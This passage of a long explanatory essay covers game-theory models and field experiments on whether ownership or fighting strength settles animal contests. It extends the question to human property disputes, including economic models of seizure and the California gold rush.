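Earlier models also favoured owners, but Kokko and colleagues found that these models assumed some advantage for owners, which in one model was a better than even chance of winning. Kokko and colleagues' own basic model makes no such assumption. *The elusive paradox*, a study of contests between parasitoid wasps, likewise reports that recent models predict few cases in which intruders win by convention, and that field studies have found very few possible examples.

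The figures of 398, 592 and 10 are not estimates of how common each outcome is in nature, because Kokko and colleagues gave every value within a wide range the same chance, and real species are not spread evenly over those ranges. The result also depends on starting from constant fighting, which they think is most plausible for a population that has not yet evolved any respect for ownership. A population that began with timid owners and bold intruders could end up with the reverse convention.

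Eshel and Sansone (1995) argued, to the contrary, that the roles of owner and intruder remain arbitrary labels and that the reverse convention can prevail. They reasoned that fights make owners and intruders swap places, so an animal in either role compares the same value of winning with the same harm from defeat. Kokko and colleagues summarise and answer this argument.

Kokko and colleagues reply that this symmetry disappears once payoffs respond to behaviour. If intruders become more aggressive, more of them die and the rest gain by waiting, but no similar effect makes it better for owners to give way when they become more aggressive. This explains why evolution usually favours owners when it starts from constant fighting. Their model also supports the claim that the reverse convention can last once established.

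### When ownership becomes evidence of strength

Strong animals are more likely to win and keep territories, so owners become stronger than non-owners on average. Kokko and colleagues trace this idea to Parker (1974) and also cite Leimar and Enquist's *Effects of asymmetries in owner-intruder conflicts* (1984). An intruder that can't judge an owner's strength can still use ownership as a clue to it.

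Parker and Rubenstein's "owner wins" rule requires that owners usually have the advantage. They could have it because strong fighters tend to become owners, even if holding a territory doesn't make an animal any stronger.

To test the effect, Kokko and colleagues added two classes of fighter, strong and weak. Each animal is assigned to a class at random, regardless of its parents' strength. The chance that a strong animal beats a weak one, here called x, can range from 0.5 to 1. Each animal knows only whether it is an owner or an intruder, not its own strength or its opponent's.

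In one comparison, intruders challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When half were born strong and always beat the weak, challenges fell to about 23 per cent. In that case, 94 per cent of owners were strong, compared with 48 per cent of non-owners.

Those percentages imply the following chances of winning for an intruder that meets a random owner and fights.

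| What is true of the intruder and owner | Intruder's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Intruder of unknown strength, random owner | 27% |
| Strong intruder, random owner | 53% |
| Weak intruder, random owner | 3% |
| Strong intruder, strong owner | 50% |
| Strong intruder, weak owner | 100% |

Intruders in the model can act only on the first row. They would win about one fight in four, compared with one in two if all animals were equally strong, so they challenge less often. This benefits the 6 per cent of owners that are weak, because intruders can't tell them apart from other owners, although any strong intruder could beat them.

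If intruders knew their own strength, weak ones would have little reason to challenge owners and strong ones would have much more. If they could also see the owner's strength, a strong intruder could identify weak owners and be certain of beating them. Ownership would no longer protect a weak owner, because intruders would learn more from seeing its weakness than from seeing that it held a territory. The percentages in the table would also change as weak owners lost their territories.

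Differences in strength can therefore support ownership or override it, depending on what the intruder can see. An intruder that sees only that the territory has an owner responds to the average owner, who is strong. If it can compare its own strength with that of the particular owner it faces, the override threshold applies to that pair.

Even when animals could not see strength, making fights more predictable increased respect for owners only slightly across the range of conditions that Kokko and colleagues examined. In one case, where a defeat killed 35 per cent of the time, populations of equally strong animals fought constantly, and 78 per cent of intruders still challenged when strong animals always beat weak ones. Most of the respect for owners in the model comes from how fighting affects vacancies and the value of a territory.

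The sorting also depends on some animals continuing to fight. If every intruder gave way, non-owners would get territories only when owners died, and a weak animal would be as likely as a strong one to be nearest the vacant territory. In this model, owners would then be no stronger on average than non-owners, so an intruder could infer nothing about an owner's strength from its ownership.

Even where animals fight constantly, strong fighters can become increasingly common among owners. Owners then win most of their fights against intruders, even though no intruder holds back out of respect for ownership. Kokko and colleagues therefore distinguish an animal's willingness to fight from the result of the fight. Researchers cannot tell from a record of who won how many intruders were deterred by ownership.

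## What animal contests show when ownership and strength disagree

To find out whether ownership or strength matters more, researchers have to see what a stronger animal does when it meets a weaker owner. Such meetings may be uncommon in nature because strong fighters tend to hold territories already. Researchers therefore create them by removing an owner so that another animal can settle, or by staging contests between animals of known size.

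### The speckled wood butterfly

The best-known experiment on ownership did not measure strength. In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies spent about five weeks in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, watching male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight. He later told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that he had not yet come across Maynard Smith and Parker's theory. He wanted to know whether an animal becomes harder to evict once it has had time to learn a territory.

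When a second male flew into an occupied patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the intruder left. When Davies caught the owner, a male from the treetops settled in his place. When Davies then released the first owner, the newcomer won every time, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the first owner had held it for several hours.

In about five cases, Davies released a second male onto an occupied patch without the owner noticing. Both males then behaved as owners, and when they met, the contest escalated sharply. The swallowtails that had held the same hilltop on alternate days behaved similarly.

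Davies worried that time in the net had weakened the first owners, so he released some of them onto empty patches, and they quickly settled again. This shows that they could fly and still wanted a patch, but not that they were fit to fight. He also marked males with spots of several colours and never checked whether the colour mattered. Colour might have affected the contests, since *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* describes an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which speckled wood males with a red mark won more contests than males with a green one. Still, the marks are unlikely to have made the newcomer win every time.

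Other researchers got different results with the same species. In *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed males fighting over sunlit patches and found that early fights lasted 50 to 85 seconds on average. Leimar and McNamara report that an owner who left his patch and returned to find another male there usually won it back after an aerial contest.

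Kemp and Wiklund then ran experiments on two populations and concluded in *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) that residence is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They think residents win because more aggressive males tend to become residents and because each win makes the next one more likely. They rejected the idea that residents win because the sun has warmed their bodies.

Some later evidence supports this. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* tested males that had never been in a territorial contest. The more active males were more likely to win, while age and body shape made little difference. Leimar and McNamara also cite an experiment in a large outdoor cage, where males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and won more often. Fighting ability in these butterflies may therefore be largely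 a willingness to persist, which is hard to observe and can change within a day.

Davies's result is still hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the best fighters hold the patches, the owners he released should have beaten most of the newcomers, but they didn't. Davies now doubts that ownership was an arbitrary cue, but he still thinks intruders left quickly because a long fight wasn't worthwhile. Patches often fell vacant, and most males eventually got one. He expects longer contests where patches are scarcer. His explanation fits Grafen's account of the species, but his experiment can't confirm it because he didn't vary the supply of patches.

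It's also unclear whether these encounters are contests in the models' sense. Butterflies have no weapons, and Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, argues that males chase each other because they cannot reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. On this view, the first male to give up hope of mating flies away, and the other keeps the patch. There would then be no fight to lose, and D would have no clear meaning.

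### Experiments in which the same animals swap roles

In Kummer's baboon experiment, which Maynard Smith and Parker cite, two males each deferred to the other when the other was the owner. Unless they were exactly equal in strength, the stronger male must have given way to a weaker owner in one of the two trials. The experiment doesn't show how much stronger he was, so it can't show how large an advantage would have made him stop deferring.

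Zebra spiders, small jumping spiders that often live on walls, switch roles on their own, alternating between sitting still and wandering. Jacques and Dill (1980), in *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, put females on an artificial wall and recorded 304 contests during 22 one-hour sessions. Stationary spiders won 74 of their 80 contests. Wandering spiders won 84 of 224, mostly against other wanderers, and only three contests led to physical contact.

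Differences between individuals don't explain this well, because the pattern held whether spiders wandered a lot or a little. The place didn't seem valuable either. Spiders stayed in one spot for only about six minutes on average, and well-fed spiders won from a stationary position as often as hungry ones. This is among the clearest evidence for an ownership convention, though Jacques and Dill caution that familiarity with an area may give some advantage in the field. They did not test whether a much larger wanderer would also retreat.

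### Rivals of unequal size

Funnel-web spiders show the pattern expected if ownership decides contests between evenly matched rivals and strength decides the rest. In field experiments that Hammerstein and Riechert published in 1988, owners won only when the size difference was small, according to a review by Kokko and colleagues.

Maynard Smith explains that these spiders vibrate the web early in a dispute, which reveals any difference in mass, and the lighter one retreats without fighting. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Since lead adds mass but no muscle, the opponent must be reacting to apparent strength. A spider that seems heavy enough might therefore take a web from an owner it could not beat in a fight.

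Owning a burrow makes a fiddler crab of the species *Uca annulipes* a stronger opponent. Michael Jennions and Patricia Backwell found in 1996 that both size and residence affected the results of fights over burrows. Kokko and colleagues list this among the cases where residents fight from a better position. A larger intruder may then be more likely to lose than win, and if it retreats, it may simply be avoiding a stronger opponent. Judging strength by body size alone would overestimate how much the crabs respect ownership.

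In sand gobies, small fish whose males fight over nest sites, winners are on average 16.3 per cent larger than losers, according to Osborne and colleagues (2012). This average includes large owners driving away small intruders, so it isn't the size advantage at which intruders start to win. In the review by Kokko and colleagues, one field study of this species found an effect of size but none of ownership, with larger males tending to hold the nests. A laboratory study found that both mattered and that owning a nest improved a male's ability to fight.

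In *Dominance, prior occupancy and Winter residency in the great tit (Parus major)*, Sandell and Smith report an aviary experiment in which prior residence determined dominance between birds of the same age. When neither bird had been there first, older birds dominated younger ones. But when the younger bird was the resident, it often became dominant, especially if it was large relative to the older bird. Residence could therefore offset a moderate disadvantage more easily than a large one.

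An owner can also keep its territory but lose part of what makes it valuable. In *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis)*, Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues (2016) watched 20 males defend patches of flowers in a Mexican forest for 160 hours in total. No owner lost his territory, but the males, which weighed about 3.5 grams, often failed to keep out two larger species, one about a third heavier and the other about twice as heavy. Larger intruders kept feeding even when the owner tried to chase them.

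| Intruders | Number of intrusions | Chased by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Same species | 110 | 55 (50%) |
| Larger species | 87 | 32 (37%) |

Owners never lost their territories to stronger intruders, but they often failed to keep those intruders away from the nectar. The larger species mostly travel between scattered flowers rather than defend territories, so they had little reason to evict the owner.

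### An apparent trade-off in elephant seals

Fights between male northern elephant seals seem at first to show how much extra strength makes up for shorter residence. For *Resource-holding power asymmetries, the prior residence effect, and reproductive payoffs*, Haley videotaped fights on a Californian island over three breeding seasons. He estimated the males' weights from photographs and counted the days each had been on the beach. In each fight, he treated the male that had been there longer as the resident.

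Winners were usually either heavier newcomers or lighter residents, and neither weight nor time on the beach predicted the winner on its own. Among high-ranking males, Haley's fitted line implies that a winner 200 kilograms lighter than his opponent had been on the beach about 12 days longer, while a winner 200 kilograms heavier had been there about 9 days less.

This pattern could reflect a trade-off, but it could also appear if the winners were random. Most fights were between a heavier newcomer and a lighter resident, so either outcome would produce one of the two kinds of winner. Males do not eat while ashore and lose about 36 per cent of their arrival weight over the season, so late arrivals would tend to be heavier anyway. A male facing an opponent with both advantages may also leave before a fight starts. Haley's data cannot separate these explanations.

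Haley found that residents that won long fights went on to mate significantly more than the males they defeated, but newcomers that won long fights did not. If residents have more to gain from winning, they have a reason other than convention to fight heavier opponents.

### Comparing the switch with the override threshold

None of these results can be compared directly with the override threshold, which is a probability of winning an all-out fight rather than a difference in weight. To compare them, a researcher would need to know how often an animal with a given size advantage wins when neither contestant owns the prize, and how serious a defeat is relative to the prize. Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023), in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, note that researchers can rarely measure fighting ability directly. In their view, experiments seldom provide more than anecdotal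 support for one class of contest model over another.

Suppose that researchers could stage fights on neutral ground and found these odds.

| Weight advantage | Chance of winning the fight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.9 |

With V = 10 and D = 40, the override threshold is 0.8, so ownership could decide contests in which the intruder is up to 20 per cent heavier. If D were only 15, the threshold would be 0.6 and ownership could decide contests only up to a 5 per cent gap. If intruders started winning only once they were 10 per cent heavier, that would fit the model with D = 40 but contradict it with D = 15.

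Evidence would count against the model if intruders regularly left weaker owners alone despite having a chance of winning above the threshold, but the researcher would also have to show that the intruders could recognise their advantage. A switch at a smaller gap would be consistent with the model, because any switching point below the threshold is also stable.

How abruptly intruders' success rises with their weight advantage could also help distinguish a rule from fighting. If animals judge size accurately and follow a rule that favours the owner until the intruder is 20 per cent heavier, intruders should go from never getting the prize to always getting it at that point. If every encounter leads to a fight, intruders 20 per cent heavier should win only 80 per cent of the time, and a small increase in weight should make little difference. Errors in judging size would make the two patterns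 harder to tell apart.

Kokko and colleagues recommend using contestants with a wide range of strengths and plotting the intruder's chance of winning against the difference in strength. If residence has no effect, intruders should win half the contests against equally strong residents. If they win only 30 per cent, the shortfall of 20 percentage points measures the effect of residence. The curve also shows how much stronger an intruder must be to win half the time.

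### The pattern across species

Kokko and colleagues tabulated studies that examined both ownership and strength, in animals ranging from sea urchins to seals. The totals below cover the 99 results that report on both and include effects in either direction.

| | Strength had an effect | Strength had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership had an effect** | 59 | 19 |
| **Ownership had no effect** | 20 | 1 |

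These totals count how often ownership and strength mattered, not how much. Kokko and colleagues report that most studies testing one against the other found strength to be the stronger influence. In 14 of the 59 results where both mattered, owners won only when the size difference was small. The species in those 14 results include funnel-web spiders, hermit crabs, wall lizards and red squirrels.

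Some entries are also less reliable than others. Haley's elephant seal study counts as a case where both ownership and strength mattered, but its results could have arisen without either one deciding the fights. The studies also count different things as strength, so it is risky to use the totals to estimate how often each rule occurs in nature.

Kokko and colleagues found that strong residence effects usually appear in one of three situations. The rivals may be closely matched, holding the resource may improve an animal's ability to fight, or stronger animals may have become the residents in the first place. Red-shouldered widowbirds are an example of the third. In *Carotenoid-based epaulettes reveal male competitive ability*, Pryke and Andersson (2003) removed 42 territorial males, and males without territories quickly filled the gaps. In captivity, former residents strongly dominated the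 males that had lacked territories. Because they kept their advantage away from the territory, much of it must have come from the birds themselves.

In some species, arriving first has no detectable effect on which animal wins. *Behavioral dominance interactions between two species of burying beetles* (2023) compared 17 sets of contests between two beetle species that compete for carcasses. The heavier beetle tended to win, regardless of species, and reaching the carcass first did not predict dominance.

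Stakes can matter more than ownership or strength. In *Asymmetric contests over resources for survival and migration*, researchers offered food to wild bluethroats, small migratory birds. Where the birds were moulting before migration, lean birds beat fatter ones regardless of size, probably because they needed the food more. At a stopover during migration, larger birds dominated regardless of fat reserves. Prior occupancy had no effect at either site. An experiment at only one site would have been misleading about what settles contests in this species.

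### Contests that end before a fight

Most of this evidence comes from fights, but an intruder that respects ownership leaves without fighting. Kokko and colleagues warn that studies of fights can therefore miss the behaviour that an ownership convention should produce. In a 1994 study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish, George Turner excluded the 95 per cent of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

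Leaving out encounters in which the intruder retreats without fighting can reverse the apparent result. If intruders retreat at once in 95 of 100 encounters and win 3 of the fights in the other five, owners win only 40 per cent of fights but keep the prize in 97 per cent of encounters. Intruders confident enough to fight are probably stronger than average, so counting only fights would make strength look more decisive than it is.

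Intruders can also retreat for reasons other than respect for ownership. Some may have been looking for a vacancy, as Grafen suggested, and never intended to challenge anyone. Others may have left because they saw that the owner was stronger. *Male Pagurus minutus hermit crabs use multiple types of information* (2023) recorded both early retreats and fights, and found that intruders gave up without escalating more often when they were smaller relative to the male guarding a female, and more often after a defeat.

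Watching who attacks first can help separate willingness to fight from ability to win. Kokko and colleagues cite work on two species of crayfish in which owners started most conflicts, even when they were smaller. In freshwater angelfish, owners attacked more often than intruders regardless of size. Since strength doesn't explain these differences, the findings suggest that ownership affects willingness to fight even if it doesn't always determine who wins. They don't show whether owners fight more readily because of a convention or because they value the territory more.

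Contests between speckled wood butterflies in Kemp and Wiklund's experiments always began immediately. Kokko and colleagues take this to mean that intruders were not holding back, and that residents won because they were better fighters.

### Whether owners' other advantages matter

Many field workers have looked for an advantage that would explain why owners win. Maynard Smith thought such advantages were usually irrelevant, and in his 1989 commentary he suspected that some of these researchers wanted to prove the theory wrong. Kokko and colleagues likewise argue that even when owners are found to be stronger, a convention may also help decide who wins.

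This is a fair objection to treating any advantage as a complete explanation. But it doesn't show that ownership would still settle the contest if the advantage disappeared. To find out, researchers have to vary the advantage and see whether the result changes.

In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, John Krebs removed resident pairs of great tits for short periods and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had held the territory, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. As the replacement period lengthened, fights became more severe, then less severe again.

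A rule that the current occupant wins would have favoured the replacements from the start, as it seemed to do in Davies's butterflies. The gradual change in great tits suggests that a territory becomes more valuable to a bird as it learns about the place. Fights would then be fiercest when both pairs valued the territory about equally. Alternatively, both pairs may have regarded themselves as owners at first, and the former residents' claim may have weakened with time. Under either explanation, being there first was not enough to settle the contest.

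Davies himself now thinks that ownership usually accompanies some real difference in fighting ability. Maynard Smith's reply still rebuts one bad inference against the theory, but later experiments have provided few clear cases in which a convention settles contests on its own.

### Species in which intruders win

Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat. One is a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*, which J. W. Burgess described in 1976. The other is the goldeye, a freshwater fish, which D. A. Fernet and R. J. F. Smith studied in captivity the same year. The spider case is disputed, and Kokko and colleagues cite Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams for another view.

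Jacques and Dill cite a possible explanation from Parker for why such behaviour is so rare. If newcomers always win, a displaced owner can retreat a short way, return as a newcomer and take the territory back, so displacement would not settle the dispute. Under the ordinary convention, an owner that returned would be the intruder and would have to leave.

Confusion about ownership may also favour owners. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (2014) found that the ordinary convention is stable under a wider range of conditions when intruders sometimes mistake themselves for owners, for example after the real owner has been away. The effect was too small to fully explain why the reverse convention is so rare.

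A rule that favours weaker animals would be equally surprising. The tropical butterfly *Heliconius sara* is a possible example, since Takeuchi reports that its territory owners are smaller than intruders, whereas owners in several other butterflies are larger. But size may be a poor guide to strength in an animal that competes by flying. In other butterfly species, owners may have more or less flight muscle than intruders, have larger or smaller fat reserves, and be older or younger. A small *H. sara* male that keeps his territory may be the better flier and therefore the stronger competitor.

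## Why a stronger party may leave a weaker owner alone

An intruder that is certain to win has nothing to fear from D, but taking something by force usually has a downside for the winner too, at least among people. This downside matters most in very uneven contests, where the risk of defeat no longer deters the stronger party.

### A cost that winners also pay

Let c be a cost that a fighter pays whether it wins or loses. An intruder facing an owner that will fight back now gains by attacking only if

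xV − (1 − x)D > c,

which means that x must exceed (D + c)/(D + V). When c is zero, this is the override threshold a/(1 + a). With V = 10 and D = 40, each extra unit of c raises the threshold by 0.02.

| c | Override threshold | Intruder with x = 0.95 expects | Intruder with x = 1 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +7.5 | +10 |
| 2 | 0.84 | +5.5 | +8 |
| 5 | 0.90 | +2.5 | +5 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.5 | +2 |
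| 10 | 1.00 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 12 | None | −4.5 | −2 |

At x = 1 the condition becomes V > c, so the owner is safe from an intruder that is certain to win only if c exceeds the value of the prize. That is a high threshold, but D would have to be much larger than c to deter a likely winner on its own. With D at 40, a c of just over 9.5 stops an intruder that wins 99 fights out of 100. Without c, D would have to be more than 990.

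An owner that is certain to lose, however, has little reason to impose c by resisting. With D = 40 and c = 5, it ends up 45 worse off by resisting than by leaving. An intruder that knows this can expect to get the prize without a fight, and so without incurring c. The weaker side's threat fails for a similar reason under the V/K rule. Losses that come from the taking itself protect even an owner that would run, because the intruder suffers them whether or not the owner resists.

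### An economy in which taking is free

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) modeled an economy in which neither kind of cost exists. There is no ownership, everyone knows everyone else's strength ranking, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker one holds. In the terms used here, x is 1 and c is 0. They deliberately left out the cost of using power because textbook models of trade also leave out the costs of trading and of enforcing property rights.

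The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that they could take from someone weaker or pick up unclaimed. One such equilibrium results if the strongest person chooses first from everything there is, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. For example, three people might each need one of three houses. The strongest takes the house by the river, the second strongest wanted that house too but takes the one on the hill, and the weakest gets the one in the wood. Who lived where at the start doesn't affect this outcome.

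In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, the weakest person's house is safe because nobody stronger wants a second one. They assume that each person can consume only so much, and accept that without this limit the strongest would end up with everything. They defend the limit for physical needs but agree that a limited desire for wealth isn't plausible. A weak owner therefore depends on stronger people having enough, and has little protection if they want wealth, status or influence.

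Under standard assumptions, the outcome is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. An efficient outcome need not be fair. Piccione points out in his closing remarks that the outcome can also be inefficient once people have to produce the goods. If there are several ways to make what the strongest person wants, that person may take a mix of inputs that leaves the others with less than they could have had.

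The ranking can reflect more than physical force. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a book chapter that closely follows the 2007 article, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) add rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm. The stronger side may lose very little by using these kinds of power.

In an earlier article, Piccione and Rubinstein (2004) attached a small cost to taking. In the simplest version of that model, stronger people start out richer, and each takes the wealth of the person ranked just below. Stronger people are still richer afterwards. A large cost changes this, as the example with five people shows. The last column subtracts the cost from what each taker ends up with.

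| Rank in strength | Starting wealth | Final wealth if c is close to 0 | Final wealth if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At c = 25, the two weakest people keep what they have because neither holds enough to be worth taking. The third person is stronger than both but holds enough to be worth taking, and loses everything. A cost that an attacker is certain to bear therefore protects small holdings first, whoever owns them. Weak owners with large holdings are most at risk.

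### Where the cost comes from

Fighting can destroy part of the prize, an effect studied in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017). If a fight ruins four tenths of a prize worth 10, an intruder with x = 0.95 and D = 40 expects 3.7 from attacking instead of 7.5. Only a winner suffers this loss, so it lowers V rather than adding to c, but the two have the same effect for an intruder certain to win.

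An owner's threat to destroy the prize is also more credible than a threat to fight for it. If the attacker is sure to win, an owner that fights gets hurt and gains nothing, but one that burns its crop loses only what it was about to lose anyway. The threat is less credible if the attacker can punish the owner afterwards or if the owner hopes to get the prize back.

A stronger party that attacks an owner loses the chance to trade with them, even if the owner surrenders at once. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) shows that the ownership convention is stable in the Hawk-Dove game however rarely an individual gets to be an owner, as long as the harm from fighting is large enough. (Yee holds that harm fixed, so the result doesn't answer Grafen's point about desperados.) Yee then lets owners buy and sell, and finds that those who trade do better than those who only hold.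 A stronger party that could trade with the owner is therefore better off attacking only if an attack yields more than trade would. If trade would yield 6, then at x = 0.95 and c = 2 trading is better, because an attack yields only 5.5.

Trade after a seizure, by contrast, makes attacking a weaker owner more attractive. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) analyses contests between players who differ in strength and in how much they value the prize, and who may be able to resell it afterwards. Suppose a field is worth 10 to its owner but only 2 to a stronger neighbour, who would certainly win a fight at a cost of c = 4. Without resale, the neighbour leaves the field alone. But if the neighbour can sell it back for 7, taking it brings a profit of 3. Resale puts the prize in the hands of whoever values it most, but the paper cites earlier work in which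 resale increases spending on the contest so much that the players are worse off overall.

Allies help an owner by lowering the intruder's chance of winning and by making even a victory costly. If they reduce x from 0.95 to 0.85 and raise c from 0 to 5, the intruder's expected payoff falls from +7.5 to −2.5. The jungle model leaves out alliances, and Piccione reports that preliminary work on adding them found their stability to be "a subtle issue". For example, a weak owner's allies may prefer to join the attacker and share the prize.

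The case of John Sutter, a rancher in Mexican California, shows how allies can help a weaker owner and the limits of that help. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, recounts that the Mexican authorities threatened to expel Sutter after he bought old cannons and muskets. He gathered a large number of Indians and some white settlers and warned the authorities to stop threatening him. Mexico then sent a new governor with 600 troops. Sutter offered to submit, the two men became friends, and the governor granted him several leagues of land.

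### Punishment by third parties

Bystanders can also punish whoever takes the prize. The taker's expected loss is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. If bystanders punish half of all seizures and the taker loses 24 when punished, the expected loss is 12, which deters even a party certain to win from taking a prize worth 10. If they punish only one seizure in three, the expected loss is 8 and that party still takes the prize.

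Punishing a strong offender is risky, so bystanders need a reason to do it. Yee cites an argument by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that a norm survives only if a second norm enforces it, which in turn needs a third, and so on without end. Yee sees avoiding this regress as an advantage of the evolutionary models. They do avoid it below the override threshold, but above the threshold the convention no longer enforces itself and the regress returns. An owner depends more on other people's willingness to act as the intruder's strength increases.

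The cost of fighting may fail to protect a weaker owner if the people who decide to attack bear only part of it. Suppose a seizure brings in 10 and costs the attacking side 12 in all. The side as a whole loses 2, but a leader who keeps the prize and bears only a quarter of the cost gains 7. Econlib's *Toward a Constitutional Theory of Property Rights* discusses the Acadians, French settlers in what is now eastern Canada, and their Mi'kmaq neighbours, who respected each other's property. Both peoples made decisions by rules that favoured consensus, which made it difficult for an interest group on either side to profit from violence by pushing the cost of fighting onto everybody else.

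### The paradox of power

A stronger side may also hold back because the weaker one would fight harder. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He argued that this happens because poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, writes out the equations. Each side i divides its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F, so that

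E₁ + F₁ = R₁ and E₂ + F₂ = R₂.

Productive effort on both sides creates a joint income, and fighting effort determines how the sides divide it. In the simplest case the joint income is just E₁ + E₂, and side 1 gets the share

F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of conflict. The side that puts more resources into fighting gains only a modest advantage when m is small, but takes nearly everything when m is large.

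Moving one unit of effort from production to fighting reduces the joint income by one unit, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. The side with the smaller share loses less, so it has more reason to fight. If m is 1 and the two sides start with 70 and 30 units of resources, each puts 25 into fighting, which is 36 per cent of the richer side's resources and 83 per cent of the poorer side's. The remaining 50 becomes income, and each side gets half.

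When the gap is wider, the poorer side can't match the richer one even if it puts everything it has into fighting. The table below shows the outcome when the sides start with 90 and 10.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Richer side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 68% |
| 2 | 22.4 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 83% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 90% |
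| 4 | 19.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 | 93% |

The richer side starts with 90 per cent of the resources. Its share of income is below 90 per cent when m is 1 or 2 and about 90 per cent when m is 3. When m is 4, its share rises above 90 per cent and the paradox fails. This matches Hirshleifer's general condition that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

Even at m = 4, the richer side ends up with about 66, whereas it would have had 90 if both sides had produced and kept their own output. It would do better to leave the poorer side alone, provided that the poorer side did the same. But if the poorer side put nothing into fighting, the richer side could take everything with the slightest effort and finish with almost 100. The poorer side is safe in this model only if it can arm itself before the richer side has taken everything.

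This last conclusion depends on the formula for dividing the income. Hirshleifer had earlier compared formulas based on the ratio between the two sides' efforts with those based on the difference. A side that makes no effort gets nothing under a ratio formula if its opponent makes any, but it still keeps something under a difference formula because the attacker has to make a large effort to take the last part. Distance, hiding places or a large territory might have that effect, and a poor side with these advantages needs fewer weapons.

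### Claims in the California gold rush

Umbeck studied the gold fields of 1848 and 1849, where people had to settle ownership without a government. He defines a right to property by the holder's ability to exclude others, and he asks whether people without laws would agree on who owns what or rely on violence. Making and enforcing an agreement takes more effort when the land is valuable, because valuable land attracts more thieves. He assumes that this effort rises more slowly than the land's value, so he expects agreements to appear once the land is worth enough.

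California had little law in 1848. In February the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights and put nothing in their place. Soldiers earning 7 dollars a month deserted for the mines. The number of soldiers in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about 660 in 1848, though some of those who left had been discharged. One observer wrote that outside the villages "no authority but that of the strongest exists".

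Sutter, this time with fewer allies, again lost out to a stronger party. A carpenter working for him had found the gold, and Sutter claimed the surrounding land under an agreement with local Indians. He asked miners for up to half of what they dug up, and their diaries show that they paid something. The charge later fell to a third. His claim lasted only as long as the miners chose to honour it, and he gave up the charge altogether when a party from Oregon refused to pay in the summer of 1848.

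The first mining companies didn't assign land to anyone. Each man kept what he dug, so when one struck a rich spot, the others rushed to it. Witnesses often saw four or five men working inside a circle six feet across. Spying and crowding used up much of the gold's value, and miners soon abandoned this arrangement.

Umbeck (1981), in *Might Makes Rights*, proposed that property rights form, and are first allocated, according to people's ability to use force. For example, two miners might dispute land worth 100. The stronger would win a fight with probability 0.7, and a fight would cost each of them 15. Fighting is then worth 55 to the stronger miner and 15 to the weaker, so the stronger will refuse an equal split of 50 each. If a fight cost each of them 25, it would be worth only 45 to the stronger, and an equal split would hold. A cost that each side is sure to bear in a fight can therefore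 prevent attacks and also limit how unequal a peaceful division has to be.

Later work suggests that control of claims in the gold fields depended on more than force. McDowell (2024) says in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* that the earliest claims were barely more than rights of use, and that claim holders and claim jumpers followed strict rules from the beginning. *Order Without Law* argues against Umbeck that the mining districts' codes gave as much attention to jumpers' rights as to holders', which led to constant insecurity and litigation. A miner who took over an idle claim under such a code was following a convention, even if he was also the stronger man. Evidence that strength overrode ownership would have to come from cases in which a miner took a claim that the code still protected.

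People do not always settle, even when a settlement would save them a fight. *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence* (Clay, 2005) examines the squatter wars that broke out in California in the 1850s and 1860s, when land titles were extremely uncertain. The parties could have signed contracts that courts would enforce, but they rarely did.

### Experiments with people

Children aged 6 to 8 expect both ownership and strength to affect who wins a conflict. Psychologists told them about conflicts between other people and asked who would win, varying who owned the object, who was hungrier, who was bigger or stronger, and who had the stronger allies. The children's answers followed the logic of the asymmetric war of attrition, even when several cues conflicted. They answered in a different pattern when asked how hard somebody would search for something, so they weren't just favouring whoever had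 the most advantages.

The psychologists chose children this young partly because modern Western societies penalise the use of physical strength, and these rules could influence older people's answers. That is a sign of how much third parties matter among adults. But the children were predicting other people's fights, and a child who expects the owner to win may think that owners deserve the object, want it more or can count on help.

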